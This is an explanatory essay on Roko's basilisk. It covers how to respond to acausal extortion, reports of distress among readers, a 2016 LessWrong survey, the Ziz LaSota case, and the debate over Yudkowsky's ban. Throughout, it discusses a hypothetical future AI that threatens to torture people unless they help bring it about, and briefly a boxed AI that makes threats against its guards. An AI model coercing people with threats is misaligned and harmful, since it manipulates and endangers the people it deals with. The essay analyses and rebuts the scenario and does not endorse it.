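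Andrew Critch, whom *Worrying less about acausal extortion* quotes at length, also expects other agents to matter. He argues that if civilisations can deal with each other without communicating, they will form something like a society, with shared norms and the power to refuse certain kinds of trade. If he is right, a reader who worries about one AI is overlooking the others that might object to what it does. This would be more reassuring if we knew that the norms covered human beings, since people who make agreements with one another still kill microbes. The post describes the topic as unsettled.

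### Tiny probabilities of enormous harm

If the reader still thinks that Roko's AI is slightly more likely than its rivals, she will calculate that helping it has the higher expected value. She might conclude that she is using expected value wrongly.

She could limit how bad she counts any outcome as being, which decision theorists call bounding her utility function. Suppose she treats nothing as worse than 100,000 years of torture. Refusing to help at a one-in-a-million chance of the worst outcome then means about five weeks of torture on average, and she refuses. But she must now regard a billion years of torture as no worse than 100,000, and she would not pay a penny to have the longer sentence reduced to the shorter. The limit also fails to protect her if she thinks the threat is more probable. At one chance in 500, refusing would mean 200 years of torture on average, and she would help.

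Alternatively, she could treat very small probabilities as zero. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed ignoring anything less likely than one in 10,000. He took this to be the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within the next day, which he thought few such men worry about. One in a million is well below this threshold. But small risks add up. Someone who takes a one-in-a-million risk of death every day for 80 years has a nearly 3% chance of being killed by it, even though the rule allows her to ignore it each day. Any threshold is also somewhat arbitrary, and this one too would leave her exposed if the probability were one in 500.

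Or she could refuse as a matter of policy. According to *Roko's basilisk*, the best general response to blackmail appears to be a credible precommitment never to give in. Unlike the other two methods, this can change the probability itself, because an AI that can foresee her refusal has no reason to threaten her. That holds whether she first put the chance of the threat at one in a million or one in 500, though the same policy would not influence Pascal's God.

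This policy may not work, because an AI might threaten everyone alike or misjudge her. If it punished one refuser in a hundred million and nobody who helped, her expected loss from refusing would still be ten years of torture, against one for helping. Unless she believes the remaining risk is even smaller, she has to stick to her policy even though, by her own figures, she would do better to abandon it.

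### The reader who is neither convinced nor certain

Two people might understand Roko's argument and give it a one-in-a-million chance of being right, without believing it in any ordinary sense. One multiplies that chance by the size of the threatened punishment and decides to give away her spare income. The other changes nothing, so an AI would gain nothing by threatening him, just as it would gain nothing by threatening someone who thinks the argument is false. The first person complies without believing the argument, which gives an AI a reason to threaten her.

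Even so, she has not given the AI a reason to carry out the threat. She would pay at any probability above one in a billion, so she would almost certainly pay an AI that was bluffing. She would also pay a living swindler, who would only need to describe a longer punishment.

She may assume that there is "surely at least one chance in a million", but she has no evidence that separates one in a million from one in a trillion, and in her calculation that difference decides whether she gives everything or nothing. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* makes the related point that people reason badly about very small probabilities. In any case, she needs the difference between *r* and *h*, and she may not know whether it is positive or negative. So even if she has not ruled the threat out, she may have no reason to think that helping would make her safer.

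More thought is unlikely to settle the matter. *Worrying less about acausal extortion* argues that if such threats can work on people, then thinking about them is risky, and if they can't, worrying is mostly a waste of time. The post also lists a possibility this argument doesn't cover, that the threat is likely and people can do something practical about it. Anyone acting on that possibility would have to know which AI to help and what it wanted from them.

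## Who has been distressed by it, and whether they believed it

Roko's argument is reputed to have given people nightmares and breakdowns. If it has, it has done harm whatever a future AI does. David Auerbach expected only believers to suffer, but RationalWiki's editors reported hearing from readers who were frightened by the idea even though they considered it silly. The most dramatic stories seem to come largely from one person, who has since given a milder account.

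### The nightmares at the Singularity Institute

In 2010 Roko expected readers to object that nobody could take punishment by a CEV-based AI seriously enough to act on it. He answered that one person at SIAI, who wished to remain anonymous, had been "severely worried by this, to the point of having terrible nightmares".

Roko was describing someone else's nightmares, and this helped his case, since a threat that frightened nobody would bring in no donations. According to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, he mentioned the nightmares in the post itself, so the post can't have caused them.

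Roughly a decade later, LessWrong users were arguing about whether the basilisk had caused nervous breakdowns. One user privately contacted the person they thought Roko had meant, and posted the reply. The person confirmed that Roko had been referring to them. They said they had at times felt anxious about timeless decision theory, acausal blackmail and the possibility of living in a simulation, though not about "the Basilisk" in particular, both before and during their visiting fellowship at SIAI in 2009–10. They would not call any of it a nervous breakdown, and thought that nobody watching them or reading their posts would have noticed much unusual. The anxieties had faded and had not troubled them for about ten years.

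This is the closest thing to a first-hand account of the original case, although it came through an intermediary and long after the events. The person neither confirmed nor denied the nightmares. Roko presented the fear as a reaction to the scenario in his post, but the person remembered a broader anxiety that had begun before the fellowship and drew on several related ideas.

### How one person became several

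In his deletion notice, Yudkowsky blamed the post for psychological damage to some readers. Either he meant people other than the SIAI fellow, or he was counting someone whose troubles had begun before the post. He did not say how many readers he meant, what had happened to them or how he knew. The commenters who complained that Roko had made them targets are the obvious candidates, and some of them may have been badly frightened. But Yudkowsky wrote the notice within hours of his angry reply to Roko, too soon for anyone to know whether the damage would last.

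In 2012 the New York Observer repeated a rumour that the thread had disappeared after a reader had a nervous breakdown. Two years later, Auerbach wrote in Slate that, according to Yudkowsky, Roko had given nightmares to "several LessWrong users" and brought them "to the point of breakdown". Auerbach may have combined Roko's remark about one person's nightmares, Yudkowsky's deletion notice, which referred to more than one person, and the Observer's rumour of a breakdown. The deletion notice and the angry reply, as RationalWiki quotes them, do not mention a breakdown.

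By 2021 an online encyclopedia's entry on LessWrong claimed that Yudkowsky had reported nervous breakdowns in some readers, and left out the nightmares. A LessWrong user who checked the entry's references concluded that the whole story was Roko's sentence about one person, distorted through retelling. Another user, who remembered reading Yudkowsky's angry reply in 2010, thought it quite likely that somebody had said something of the sort at the time. This is hard to rule out because Yudkowsky deleted the discussion.

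The anthropologist Beth Singler is more cautious, writing in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2018) that the thought experiment "caused uproar and anxiety" on the forum. The uproar is easy to document, but her wording would be accurate even if only a few people had been anxious.

### What Roko regretted

Roko left the forum after Yudkowsky's rebuke and deleted everything he had written there. He came back a few months later and tried to put other people off these ideas by saying he wished he had never learned about them. The science news site IFLScience, in *Roko's basilisk*, quotes him telling LessWrong's users that three smart people thought spreading the argument was a bad idea, and that two of them had at first seen nothing wrong with it. He added that anyone who still wanted to know more deserved what they got.

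Roko's figure of about one in 500 was his own rough probability for the harm he feared, not the proportion of readers who had been harmed. He did not explain how he reached it. By that estimate he would almost certainly be fine, yet he regretted following the link that first led him to think about transhumanism, the movement that hopes to use technology to overcome human limits.

This is good first-hand evidence that someone can be frightened by the argument while thinking it very probably won't hurt him. But Roko described regret and fear rather than nightmares or illness, and Yudkowsky's public rebuke may also have affected how he felt about the subject. According to RationalWiki's article, Roko was arguing by 2020 that the many-gods objection to Pascal's wager also defeats the basilisk.

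### What the 2016 survey found

These accounts concern a few people and give little indication of how common the fear was. *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* has figures for a much larger group. The survey ran from 24 March to 1 May 2016, about half a year after LessWrong lifted its ban, and drew 3,083 respondents from the forum and from the blogs and social media where many of its users had moved. Its author gave the basilisk a whole section, thinking one or two questions would leave too much room for speculation. Of the 2,077 people who answered the section's first question, 1,521 said they knew what the thought experiment was.

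| Question | Yes | Qualified yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you think Roko's argument for the Basilisk is correct? | 75 (5.1%) | 339 (23.1%) | 1,055 (71.8%) |
| Have you ever felt any sort of anxiety about the Basilisk? | 142 (8.8%) | 189 (11.8%) | 1,275 (79.4%) |
| Are you currently worrying about the Basilisk? | 29 (1.8%) | 60 (3.7%) | 1,522 (94.5%) |

People who gave the qualified yes to the first question thought the argument was correct but that, for other reasons, its conclusions did not apply. Those who gave it to the other two said they worried only because they worried about everything.

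331 people had felt some anxiety, and 75 accepted the argument without qualification. Even if all 75 were among the anxious, the other 256, more than three-quarters of the anxious group, had felt anxious without fully accepting it. Missing answers weaken this a little, because 137 more people answered the question about anxiety than the one about correctness. If all 137 were anxious and fully accepted the argument, and everyone who answered the question about correctness also answered the one about anxiety, 119 people would still have felt anxious without fully accepting it.

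The 339 qualified answers are not counted here as belief, because someone who thinks that the conclusions don't apply is not expecting punishment. The survey's author also found that these people were about as likely to donate to MIRI, the renamed SIAI, as people who had answered no, and took this as a sign that the two answers meant much the same thing. Counting the qualified answers as belief would bring the number of believers to 414, enough to include everybody who had been anxious.

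Timing is a more serious difficulty. Respondents were asked whether they had ever been anxious, but only whether they accepted the argument in 2016, when they took the survey. A reader who believed it for a week in 2011, panicked and then saw what was wrong with it would be counted as anxious and unbelieving. The question about current worry avoids this problem, but only 89 people said they were worrying, against 75 believers and well over a hundred missing answers, so nearly all the current worriers could have been believers. The survey therefore shows that many people who had been anxious did not accept the argument in 2016. Some of them probably never had, since it would be surprising if all of them had once believed it and changed their minds.

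People can also accept the argument without thinking it dangerous. The survey asked about basilisk-like thought experiments in general, and only 36 of the 75 believers thought these were dangerous for reasons of decision theory. The analysis gives percentages, which work out to 20 people who chose only that answer and 16 who also chose social dangers. The author wondered whether some of the other believers thought the basilisk was a good thing, having heard secondhand that Roko himself thought so because people could trade with a future superintelligence for rewards as well as be threatened with punishment.

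Some of the 75 may not have been believers. In almost any poll, a few percent of respondents will agree to something absurd, and the survey's author regretted not asking whether Barack Obama was a hippopotamus, to measure how many would do so here. Eight of the 75 said they had heard of the basilisk but didn't know what it was. One claimed to have read all of a novel that the survey's author had made up to catch dishonest answers. If fewer than 75 people believed the argument, an even larger share of the anxious people did not believe it.

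Most of the worry was brief. Asked for the longest time they had spent worrying about the basilisk, 714 survey respondents said they never had, 711 chose an hour or less, and 93 chose a day or more. Of those 93, 25 had worried for a week or longer, including four who chose "years". The analysis gives 93.8% as the share of worriers who worried for no more than an hour, but that figure includes the 714 who never worried. Without them it is about 88%. The answers are also inconsistent, since 804 people reported at least a few seconds of worry but only 331 said they had ever felt anxious. Many may have counted time spent thinking about the argument as worry.

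These percentages can't be generalized to everyone who has come across the basilisk, because the respondents chose to take part and anyone who had suffered badly enough to leave the community was unlikely to be among them. RationalWiki's editors say the sample is not statistically valid, but they see the results as a sign that some concern remained. Few people seem to have avoided the subject while staying in the survey, since only eight refused to say whether they had heard of the basilisk and then went on to the question about depression that followed the section.

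The survey is also better evidence about the idea in general circulation than about the post Yudkowsky deleted. Only about a fifth of the people who said where they had read the argument named Roko's post, and almost as many named RationalWiki. Someone who first saw the argument on RationalWiki would have found the objections on the same page.

The survey found little sign that frightened people had given away all their disposable income, as Roko's singleton wanted. People who accepted the argument were about twice as likely as others to have donated to MIRI, but together they had given $6,601, roughly 5% of the total, which is about what one would expect from their numbers. Those who had ever worried were also about twice as likely to donate, and the most common amount among them was ten dollars. The survey's author suspected that most people who can worry about the basilisk already worry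 about AI and would have donated anyway, and also warned that a single respondent lying about money could distort the figures.

### The case of Ziz LaSota

In 2025 The New York Times reported that Ziz LaSota had been preoccupied with Roko's Basilisk. LaSota is the central figure in the Zizians, a small group that grew out of the rationalist community around San Francisco. The newspaper quoted her blog, where she wrote that she had come to believe a coalition of all unfriendly AIs would torture her "until the end of the universe" if she persisted in trying to save the world.

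The sentence is LaSota's own, and in it she says outright that she believed the threat. She feared that unfriendly AIs would punish her for doing too much, so giving more would have increased her danger. That is almost the opposite of the threat from Roko's friendly singleton, which a frightened donor could try to escape by giving more. The AIs she feared are closer to the rival AIs that critics invented to show that obeying Roko's AI might not be safe.

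Investigators have linked people around LaSota to several killings, including that of a US Border Patrol agent in Vermont in January 2025. Prosecutors charged other people with killing the agent and a landlord in California. In 2025 LaSota faced trespassing and weapons charges in Maryland and a federal charge of possessing firearms while a fugitive, but none accused her of killing anyone.

Her sentence about torture does not show that the basilisk led to any of this violence. It describes her own fear. The people accused of the killings may never have shared it, or may have had other reasons for what they are said to have done. It is also not obvious how the fear would lead to violence. Someone who expects to be tortured for trying to save the world has a reason to stop trying, but not to attack a landlord or a border agent.

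Anna Salamon, who directs the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, suggested a broader influence when she spoke to the newspaper about the group's beliefs. She said that the all-or-nothing view that AI will either bring utopia or kill everybody was by itself part of the way to the dynamics of a doomsday cult. A person can hold that view without having heard of the basilisk. Hundreds of people in the 2016 survey had felt anxious about the basilisk, so if it contributed to what happened around LaSota, it must have done so together with something that the vast majority of them lacked.

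### Belief, disbelief and anxiety that was already there

LaSota's fear seems to have followed from what she believed. The same is probably true of the LessWrong posters who, according to RationalWiki's article, tried to work out how to erase the evidence of their lives so that no future AI could reconstruct and torture them. Few people would go to that trouble over a threat they considered impossible. A good rebuttal might remove such a fear, because someone who comes to see that an AI would gain nothing by punishing her no longer has that reason to be afraid.

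A rebuttal helps much less when the reader already thinks the argument is wrong. RationalWiki's editors wrote part of their page for such readers, under the heading "I know it's rubbish, but I'm still anxious". They observe that people can't always reason their way out of something they reasoned themselves into, but say that others have worked through the fear and calmed down. The editors received emails from these readers, so they are better witnesses than journalists who were repeating a rumour. But they do not say how many people wrote to them, and those who ask strangers for help are likely to be among the worst affected.

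In other cases, people were already anxious and the basilisk became a new thing to worry about. The SIAI fellow's account fits this description well, as do many of the survey answers. Of the 331 people who had felt anxious about the basilisk, 189 (57%) said it was only because they worried about everything. About two-thirds of those who were worrying at the time of the survey said the same.

Auerbach had suggested in Slate that belief in the basilisk might be a "referendum on autism", and the survey's author used its mental health questions to examine this. Autistic respondents were somewhat more likely to have felt anxious about the basilisk, but the increase was much larger for people with anxiety disorders, and especially for those with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). People with schizophrenia seemed less likely to have been anxious, though the author thought this might be chance,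 given the small numbers. In 2015, a LessWrong commenter reported a similar impression of one badly upset person. The commenter did not think this person was autistic, but remembered his very strong emotions and a tendency towards "anxiety and obsession".

The link with OCD makes sense, because people with the disorder have unwanted thoughts that keep coming back, and they often know that the fear attached to them is unreasonable. In one form, called scrupulosity, the fear is about having sinned or done wrong. Roko's argument is an especially bad one to get stuck on because, if it were right, having thought about the threat would make a person more likely to be targeted. Someone who can't stop thinking about it may feel that each thought adds to the danger, and rechecking that the argument fails means thinking about it again.

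However, the survey relied on self-reports, and it cannot show whether people's anxiety disorders began before they heard of the basilisk. None of the other accounts comes from a clinician who had examined the person. The cases also overlap, since somebody with OCD may half believe the argument on a bad day and dismiss it the next morning, and Roko was frightened by a probability so low that most people would call it disbelief.

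Someone anxious about the basilisk might have worried about something else if she had never come across it. The argument would then be less to blame for her anxiety than it appears. It could still have made her anxiety worse, because a negative test result can ease a fear of illness, but no test can show her that a machine nobody has built won't punish her.

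## Whether suppressing the post was right, and what it did

In an angry comment under Roko's post, Yudkowsky said he was banning it because it might give people "horrible nightmares" and might give distant superintelligences a motive to carry out blackmail. The first reason would hold even for a moderator who was certain that no AI would ever punish anyone, since some readers do find the argument frightening. But a ban helps those readers only if it keeps the idea away from them, and it may also keep away the replies that would have calmed them.

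### From the angry reply to the end of the ban

According to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, Yudkowsky deleted the post and its comments within four hours. He had told Roko that it takes cleverness to think of something genuinely dangerous, and that he was disheartened to see somebody do so and then fail to keep quiet. In a notice, he told members to stop discussing "the banned topic" and warned that he would remove comments about it. He did not name the topic, so members who had missed the post could not tell what to avoid.

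Yudkowsky banned discussion of the subject but did not ban Roko, who left of his own accord. Other members kept raising it, sometimes in posts that tried to discuss it without revealing what it was. The moderators periodically removed comments about it, leaving pages full of the words "comment deleted".

A user called waitingforgodel responded to the ban with a threat, explained in *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours*, to raise the risk of an existential catastrophe by 0.0001% whenever Yudkowsky censored a post or comment. The user would do this by emailing or phoning conservatives about a law that they would probably like and that the user thought would make the first powerful AI less likely to be friendly. Seven weeks after making the threat, the user emailed a right-wing blogger about twenty minutes after Yudkowsky deleted a post. Members worked out that with 6.79 billion people alive, an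 extra one-in-a-million chance of extinction meant 6,790 deaths on average, not counting future generations. One asked whether the user was completely insane. Another, who also disliked the censorship, said that the threat had thrown away the moral high ground.

The user denied that this was blackmail and compared it to a fine for driving without a seat belt. Yudkowsky ignored the threat, much as he had advised people to ignore a blackmailing AI. The user carried it out anyway, having committed to punishing every deletion whether or not Yudkowsky was likely to give in. Nobody knows whether the email had any effect on the future of AI.

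About two and a half years after the deletion, Yudkowsky opened a Reddit thread where people could discuss the basilisk freely. RationalWiki's editors complain that he kept calling other people's arguments flawed but would not explain why, apparently because he thought explaining was risky. The ban on LessWrong lasted until October 2015, when Rob Bensinger, a forum member, wrote that it was no longer in effect and introduced a wiki page about the argument. He added that moderators might still delete particularly poor discussions.

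### Yudkowsky's rule for possible hazards

In 2014 Yudkowsky defended deleting the post as an obvious general procedure for any possible information hazard. He thought Roko's argument was close to others that might work, and that none of them could benefit a reader, so it didn't matter how likely they were to be true.

Yudkowsky did not say how close an idea has to be to a possible hazard before the procedure applies. Stuart Armstrong had written about acausal blackmail on LessWrong four months before Roko did, and his post was surely close to the same class of idea. A strict moderator might have had to remove much of the forum's decision theory. One user who was trying to define how blackmail differs from other bargaining reported that the ban had also covered a discussion of that question, although it wasn't exactly about Roko's idea. People need that distinction to follow Yudkowsky's own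 advice to ignore blackmail.

Another user gave a better reason to worry about similar arguments. Even if Roko's version failed, debating it publicly would encourage people who enjoy hard puzzles to compete to find a version that worked. LessWrong's members knew more decision theory than most people, so they were more likely to succeed.

The claim that the idea had no benefit is harder to defend. Roko meant his post as a warning about a flaw in coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), and anyone planning to build an AI on that basis would want to know whether he was right. Bensinger replied that Roko could have criticised utilitarian AI with something like the trolley problem, which puts no reader at risk. But the trolley problem doesn't show what Roko was claiming, that an AI pursuing CEV would threaten its own supporters if it used an acausal decision theory. A better reply is that Roko, an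 intern at SIAI, could have raised the objection there in private.

After the ban ended, one commenter suggested another benefit, which was that someone who knew about Roko's Basilisk would be better prepared to guard a captive AI that made threats like the one in Armstrong's post about the boxed AI. But Armstrong's post could serve the same purpose, and most readers will never have to guard an AI.

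People who have already met the argument have the most to gain from discussing it, because a good rebuttal may relieve their fear. Yudkowsky's claim is plausible for someone who has never heard of the basilisk and reads only Roko's post, but it is wrong for someone who read the post before Yudkowsky deleted it and wanted to know whether to worry. As the idea spread, more people had already met the argument, and the case for banning discussion weakened.

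If discussing the post has any benefit, the probability of harm matters. A moderator who refuses to estimate that probability could justify banning almost anything, since one can always imagine a worse punishment.

Yudkowsky's reasoning also compares reading the idea with not reading it, while a moderator has to choose between banning it and leaving it up. Let *A* be the number of people whom a ban keeps away from the idea, and *D* the number who find it only because of the ban. If each reader has a probability *p* of suffering a harm *H*, the ban prevents an average harm of

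(*A* − *D*) × *p* × *H*.

If *D* is larger than *A*, the ban increases the expected harm, however small *p* is. The greater the feared harm *H*, the larger the increase. Yudkowsky's defence did not address whether a ban would keep people away. The formula assumes that everyone is equally vulnerable, but LessWrong's members were probably more likely to be frightened than outsiders who came for the gossip. A ban might therefore have been worthwhile even if it brought in somewhat more outsiders than the number of members it protected.

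Yudkowsky had a stronger case when he criticised Roko for publishing an idea that Roko himself thought might harm readers. But that criticism applies only to the decision to publish. Once the post was up, Yudkowsky still had to decide what would help the people who had seen it.

If moderators follow the procedure strictly, nobody may explain why the idea fails. Yudkowsky accepted this, writing that experts should never discuss such ideas, "including describing why a particular proposal doesn't work". He had broken this rule in 2010, and he broke it again in 2014 by describing some of the obstacles. He was probably right to break it in 2014, because readers who are already frightened need reasons, and his assurance alone had not convinced his critics.

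Two LessWrong users argued about this in 2015 by comparing the idea to software. One said that a good safety engineer adds precautions even when the code looks safe. The other replied that keeping code secret leaves more mistakes in place because fewer people examine it. The first answered that nobody needs to test a program they don't intend to run. That is a fair reply for an idea that only its inventor has heard, but it did not apply to the basilisk, which many people had already read about by the time the moderators were removing comments.

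### Which hazards a false idea can pose

Bostrom's paper on information hazards covers only true information, but one of his examples shows how a true report of a false idea can hurt someone. Bob does whatever a certain scripture tells him to, and doesn't know that it commands him to drink sea water. The command is bad, but it is true that the scripture contains it, and Bob will harm himself if he finds out. Similarly, a reader who already accepts most of Roko's premises might be harmed by learning what he concluded from them, even if the conclusion is false.

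Several of Bostrom's types of hazard could apply to the basilisk.

| Type of hazard | How it does harm | Would Roko's threat have to be real? |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing too much | Having the information makes a person a target | Yes |
| Ideological | The information combines with a person's other beliefs and leads her astray | No |
| Psychological reaction | The information makes a person unhappy | No |
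| Distraction | The idea keeps drawing a person's attention against her will | No |
| Evocation | A vivid way of putting something sets off a bad state of mind | No |
| Attention | Pointing to an idea increases the risk it poses, even if it is already public | No, if the risk is distress |

Roko feared the first kind. Bostrom illustrates it with two doctors who refused to sign a false death certificate for Stalin's wife and were later executed, officially for something else.

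Yudkowsky's reply may itself have posed an evocation hazard. Many people would have had trouble following Roko's argument, which was dense and full of the forum's jargon, but anyone could understand a well-known AI theorist warning in capital letters that the idea was dangerous to think about.

The best response depends on the kind of hazard. Bostrom writes that some ideological hazards arise because people have only part of the information, and that giving them more may help. Bob would be safer if he learned why he shouldn't obey everything in the scripture. A reader who believed Roko might be safer after reading the objections, but the ban removed them. For distraction hazards, Bostrom suggests choosing the format and context carefully. A reader who can't stop thinking about the basilisk may need a short reassurance and advice on finding help more than another long debate.

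Bostrom also writes that in many cases "the best response is no response". The Alignment Forum's page quotes this in a warning against visible censorship, but Bostrom's reason is that the benefits of information may far outweigh its dangers. Someone who agreed with Yudkowsky that the basilisk had no benefits could reject that advice. They would find it harder to dismiss Bostrom's separate warning that clumsy attempts to suppress discussion often backfire, because people infer that a hidden idea must be important. His example is *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. An archived copy of Bostrom's paper shows that he had published this warning by December 2009, seven months before Yudkowsky deleted Roko's post.

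### What the ban did

People often call this kind of backfire the Streisand effect, after Barbra Streisand, whose lawsuit over a photograph of her house made the photograph famous. The effect is hard to measure here because nobody knows how well known Roko's post would have become if Yudkowsky had left it alone. According to RationalWiki, LessWrong's users often posted wild extrapolations of the site's ideas, which other members usually downvoted and ignored. Armstrong's posts on related threats attracted much less attention than Roko's. But Roko's post might have spread anyway, because he was a respected and prolific member and people like to pass on things that are supposed to be dangerous to read. The Alignment Forum's page compares the basilisk to internet horror stories and to links that people send each other as pranks.

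If the ban did make the idea famous, it took some time. According to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, the name started trending on Google only by late 2012, more than two years after the deletion. Trending is a rough measure of search interest, and it doesn't separate the effect of the ban from that of the press coverage, which the ban helped bring about.

In 2014 the webcomic xkcd mentioned the basilisk, and LessWrong members used *Todays xkcd* to discuss the likely increase in visitors. One guessed that Yudkowsky's reaction had led perhaps a hundred more people to hear of the idea. That now looks much too low, since more than 1,500 people in the 2016 survey knew what the basilisk was, and most of those who said where they had read about it named something other than Roko's post. Some of them would have heard of it anyway, but the ban plainly hadn't stopped the idea from spreading.

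Two commenters on *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours* described how the ban affected them. The first had seen Roko's argument when he posted it and had not taken it seriously. They became severely distressed only later, after reading that Yudkowsky had censored it and concluding that other people must think it was dangerous. They attributed much of the distress to existing anxiety and depression, and above all to isolation. The other commenter had no idea what was going on, felt nervous, looked up the argument and wished they hadn't.

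For other members, the ban worked as Yudkowsky had intended. One had missed the post, did not want to know what it said, and was pleased he had removed it. Another decided not to look for it after reading comments like these. But a third found the argument easily and was unharmed. These few comments, all from people who chose to write about the ban, are too few to establish which reaction was more common. They show that the ban could frighten someone who had read the original post calmly.

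Deleting the post also meant that members who were still worried could no longer read the counterarguments on the forum. A few months later, an anonymous editor added a passage to RationalWiki's article about LessWrong. The editor inferred from Yudkowsky's comments that the forum's users accepted the argument, and wrote, "Yes they really do believe that." The passage grew into a separate article, which remained the main source on the episode for several years. According to the Alignment Forum's page, RationalWiki's editors had trouble following Roko's reasoning and thought he was promoting Yudkowsky's plans for AI.

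LessWrong's members could not correct these mistakes on their own site. By the time of the xkcd strip, RationalWiki's article was at the top of Google's search results. One participant in *Todays xkcd* thought Yudkowsky had no right to complain that people were learning about the basilisk from a hostile source when he had censored the alternative. Another observed that banning a discussion removes good information and makes bad information more visible. RationalWiki's article at least contained rebuttals and advice for frightened readers, which LessWrong refused to provide.

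Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that he had "very foolishly" yelled at Roko, and that he should have made it clear that he did not believe Roko's claim about CEV. He said he had no idea the episode would blow up as it did. A researcher who had discussed the underlying ideas with Roko thought that Yudkowsky had meant well and had been willing to accept some bad publicity for SIAI to protect people. According to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, Yudkowsky also called removing the post "a huge mistake". But he still defended the general procedure in the 2014 comments, so he seems to have regretted how he applied it more than the procedure itself.

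Bensinger argues that the ban made little sense whether somebody could repair Roko's argument or not. If a repair seemed possible, Yudkowsky should not have drawn attention to the argument by scolding Roko in a public thread. If a repair didn't seem possible, continuing the ban was a poor way to teach people to take care with real information hazards. The first half of this criticism seems right, because people who see a loud warning learn where to look. Yudkowsky could reply to the second half that he was still unsure about variants nobody had found. Even so, he would have needed a reason to think the ban was keeping people from finding them, since it had made more people curious about the original.

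He continued to moderate in much the same way. In 2014 he removed people from a LessWrong Facebook group without warning, including some who had discussed an article about the basilisk. He wrote in *Todays xkcd* that he had been banning everyone who made stupid comments, and that people who mocked the basilisk were only one target. One banned member replied that he had spent months wondering what he had done wrong.

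### What a moderator could have done

Successful bans go unnoticed, so the famous examples are the ones that failed. A LessWrong user made this point in 2015, suggesting that censorship might work 99% of the time and that the basilisk might be one of the rare failures. The user described how Reddit moderators remove comments without telling the commenters, who can still see their own comments and so don't complain. The user also said that a program on one large technology forum deleted every post about the car company Tesla for more than a year before anyone noticed.

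That is some evidence that quiet removal can work, at least for a while. Yudkowsky, by contrast, replied to Roko in capitals, deleted a thread that people had already read, and announced that the subject was forbidden. He could have asked Roko privately to take the post down. After the public rebuke, Roko deleted everything else he had written on the site, so he might well have agreed to a polite request. Yudkowsky could also have deleted the post silently, but members who discovered this would have had good reason to distrust the moderators.

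If Yudkowsky had wanted to remove the post openly, he could have left a calmer notice saying that the post had upset some readers, that he thought its argument was wrong, and that anyone who was worried could write to a named person. This would have reassured people without repeating the argument. He could also have promised to review the decision after a month, when it would have been clearer whether people were forgetting the post or looking for copies.

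Yudkowsky might also have asked someone else to decide whether to delete the post. Roko had used Yudkowsky's decision theory to attack his plan for friendly AI, and Yudkowsky then deleted the attack. Bostrom warns that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and that outsiders have reason to be sceptical when insiders insist on secrecy. Nothing suggests that Yudkowsky was trying to protect his plan, since he thought Roko's objection was obviously wrong. But people who could no longer read the post had no way to check this, and they could more easily have trusted a moderator with no stake in the theory.

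The simplest alternative was to leave the post up and let members refute it, as they were already doing. Moderators could have added a short reply at the top of the thread, explaining that an AI would gain nothing from the punishment and telling anxious readers where to find help. Leaving the post up might have frightened a few people who would otherwise never have seen it. But once the subject had spread beyond LessWrong, there was little reason to withhold such an explanation. Members were still asking for an official page in 2014, and the forum published one only when it lifted the ban the following year.

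According to the Alignment Forum's page, this was a single, unusual incident that may not support strong conclusions without other examples. The incident doesn't show that moderators should never delete a frightening post. As far as anyone knows, Roko's argument was harmless apart from the distress it caused. Someone who had discovered an easy way to make a deadly virus would face a different decision, because keeping even a few capable people from learning it could save many lives.

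## How rationalists and outsiders received the episode

Most LessWrong members rejected Roko's argument when he posted it, and they spent far more time afterwards arguing about Yudkowsky's decision to suppress it than about the argument itself. While moderators were removing discussion of the argument, outsiders had to guess what members thought of it, and many assumed that they believed it.

### What members thought of the argument

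Members objected in the original thread that the AI would gain nothing by punishing anyone and that the scenario was too improbable to matter. According to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, one commenter thought that even one in a billion was too high a probability for Roko's AI. Roko asked why it should be so low, and added that a large enough benefit could outweigh the low probability anyway, because 10⁵⁰ lives were at stake. With that many lives at stake, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 10⁴⁸ lives on average, and a one-in-a-billion chance of doing so still saves 10³⁹ on average. To dismiss the scenario as improbable, members therefore also had to reject this way of multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous numbers, which some people on the forum took seriously.

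The deletion changed some members' opinion of SIAI more than their opinion of the argument. In September 2010 waitingforgodel, the user who later emailed a right-wing blogger in protest, wrote that SIAI's people had gone from "nerdy-but-fun" to "scary-cult-like-weirdos", and was no longer sure about continuing to help. The threat in Roko's scenario was supposed to bring in donations, but the attempt to suppress it may have lost the institute a supporter.

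Gwern Branwen, a writer and longtime LessWrong member, reported that "only a few LWers seem to take the basilisk very seriously". He found it funny that people were so confident about who was affected, and how, when they knew no one who was and were talking to members who weren't. His impression fits the 2016 survey, in which few respondents accepted Roko's argument.

At least one former MIRI employee did think the basilisk deserved more attention. In 2013, after leaving his job as MIRI's advocacy director, Michael Anissimov told fellow neoreactionaries (members of an anti-democratic political movement) that people were "being foolish by not taking the basilisk idea seriously". That is a weaker claim than saying the argument is correct.

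Years later, a LessWrong user wrote that almost everyone they had met in the community found the thought experiment neither especially interesting nor important nor dangerous. The only strong emotional reactions the user had heard of came from people who sneered at rationalists. The survey had found some people who did worry, so this user's experience does not represent everyone's. But it suggests that someone could spend a long time among rationalists without meeting anybody who cared much about the basilisk.

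LessWrong's own account, published when the ban ended in 2015, also describes broad rejection that grew firmer with time. It cites Peter Hurford's idea that people have a limited number of "weirdness points" to spend as a possible explanation for why the episode still hurt the community's reputation. Someone who argues for veganism may get a hearing, but someone who argues for veganism, anarchism and mind-body dualism all at once will probably seem like a person who just believes strange things. Roko's post combined several ideas that most people would find odd even on their own. Ozy Frantz, another writer in the community, had replied to Hurford that looking weird can also attract people open to new ideas. Both may be right about the basilisk, which could put off a conventional computer scientist and intrigue somebody else.

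### How the story spread

Journalists who looked up LessWrong in the early 2010s were likely to find RationalWiki's account first. Other people passed the basilisk around as a joke. In February 2013 a Twitter user told the novelist Charles Stross that it was like a grown-up version of The Game, a prank in which anyone who remembers the game loses. The user had retweeted Stross so that all his friends would lose too.

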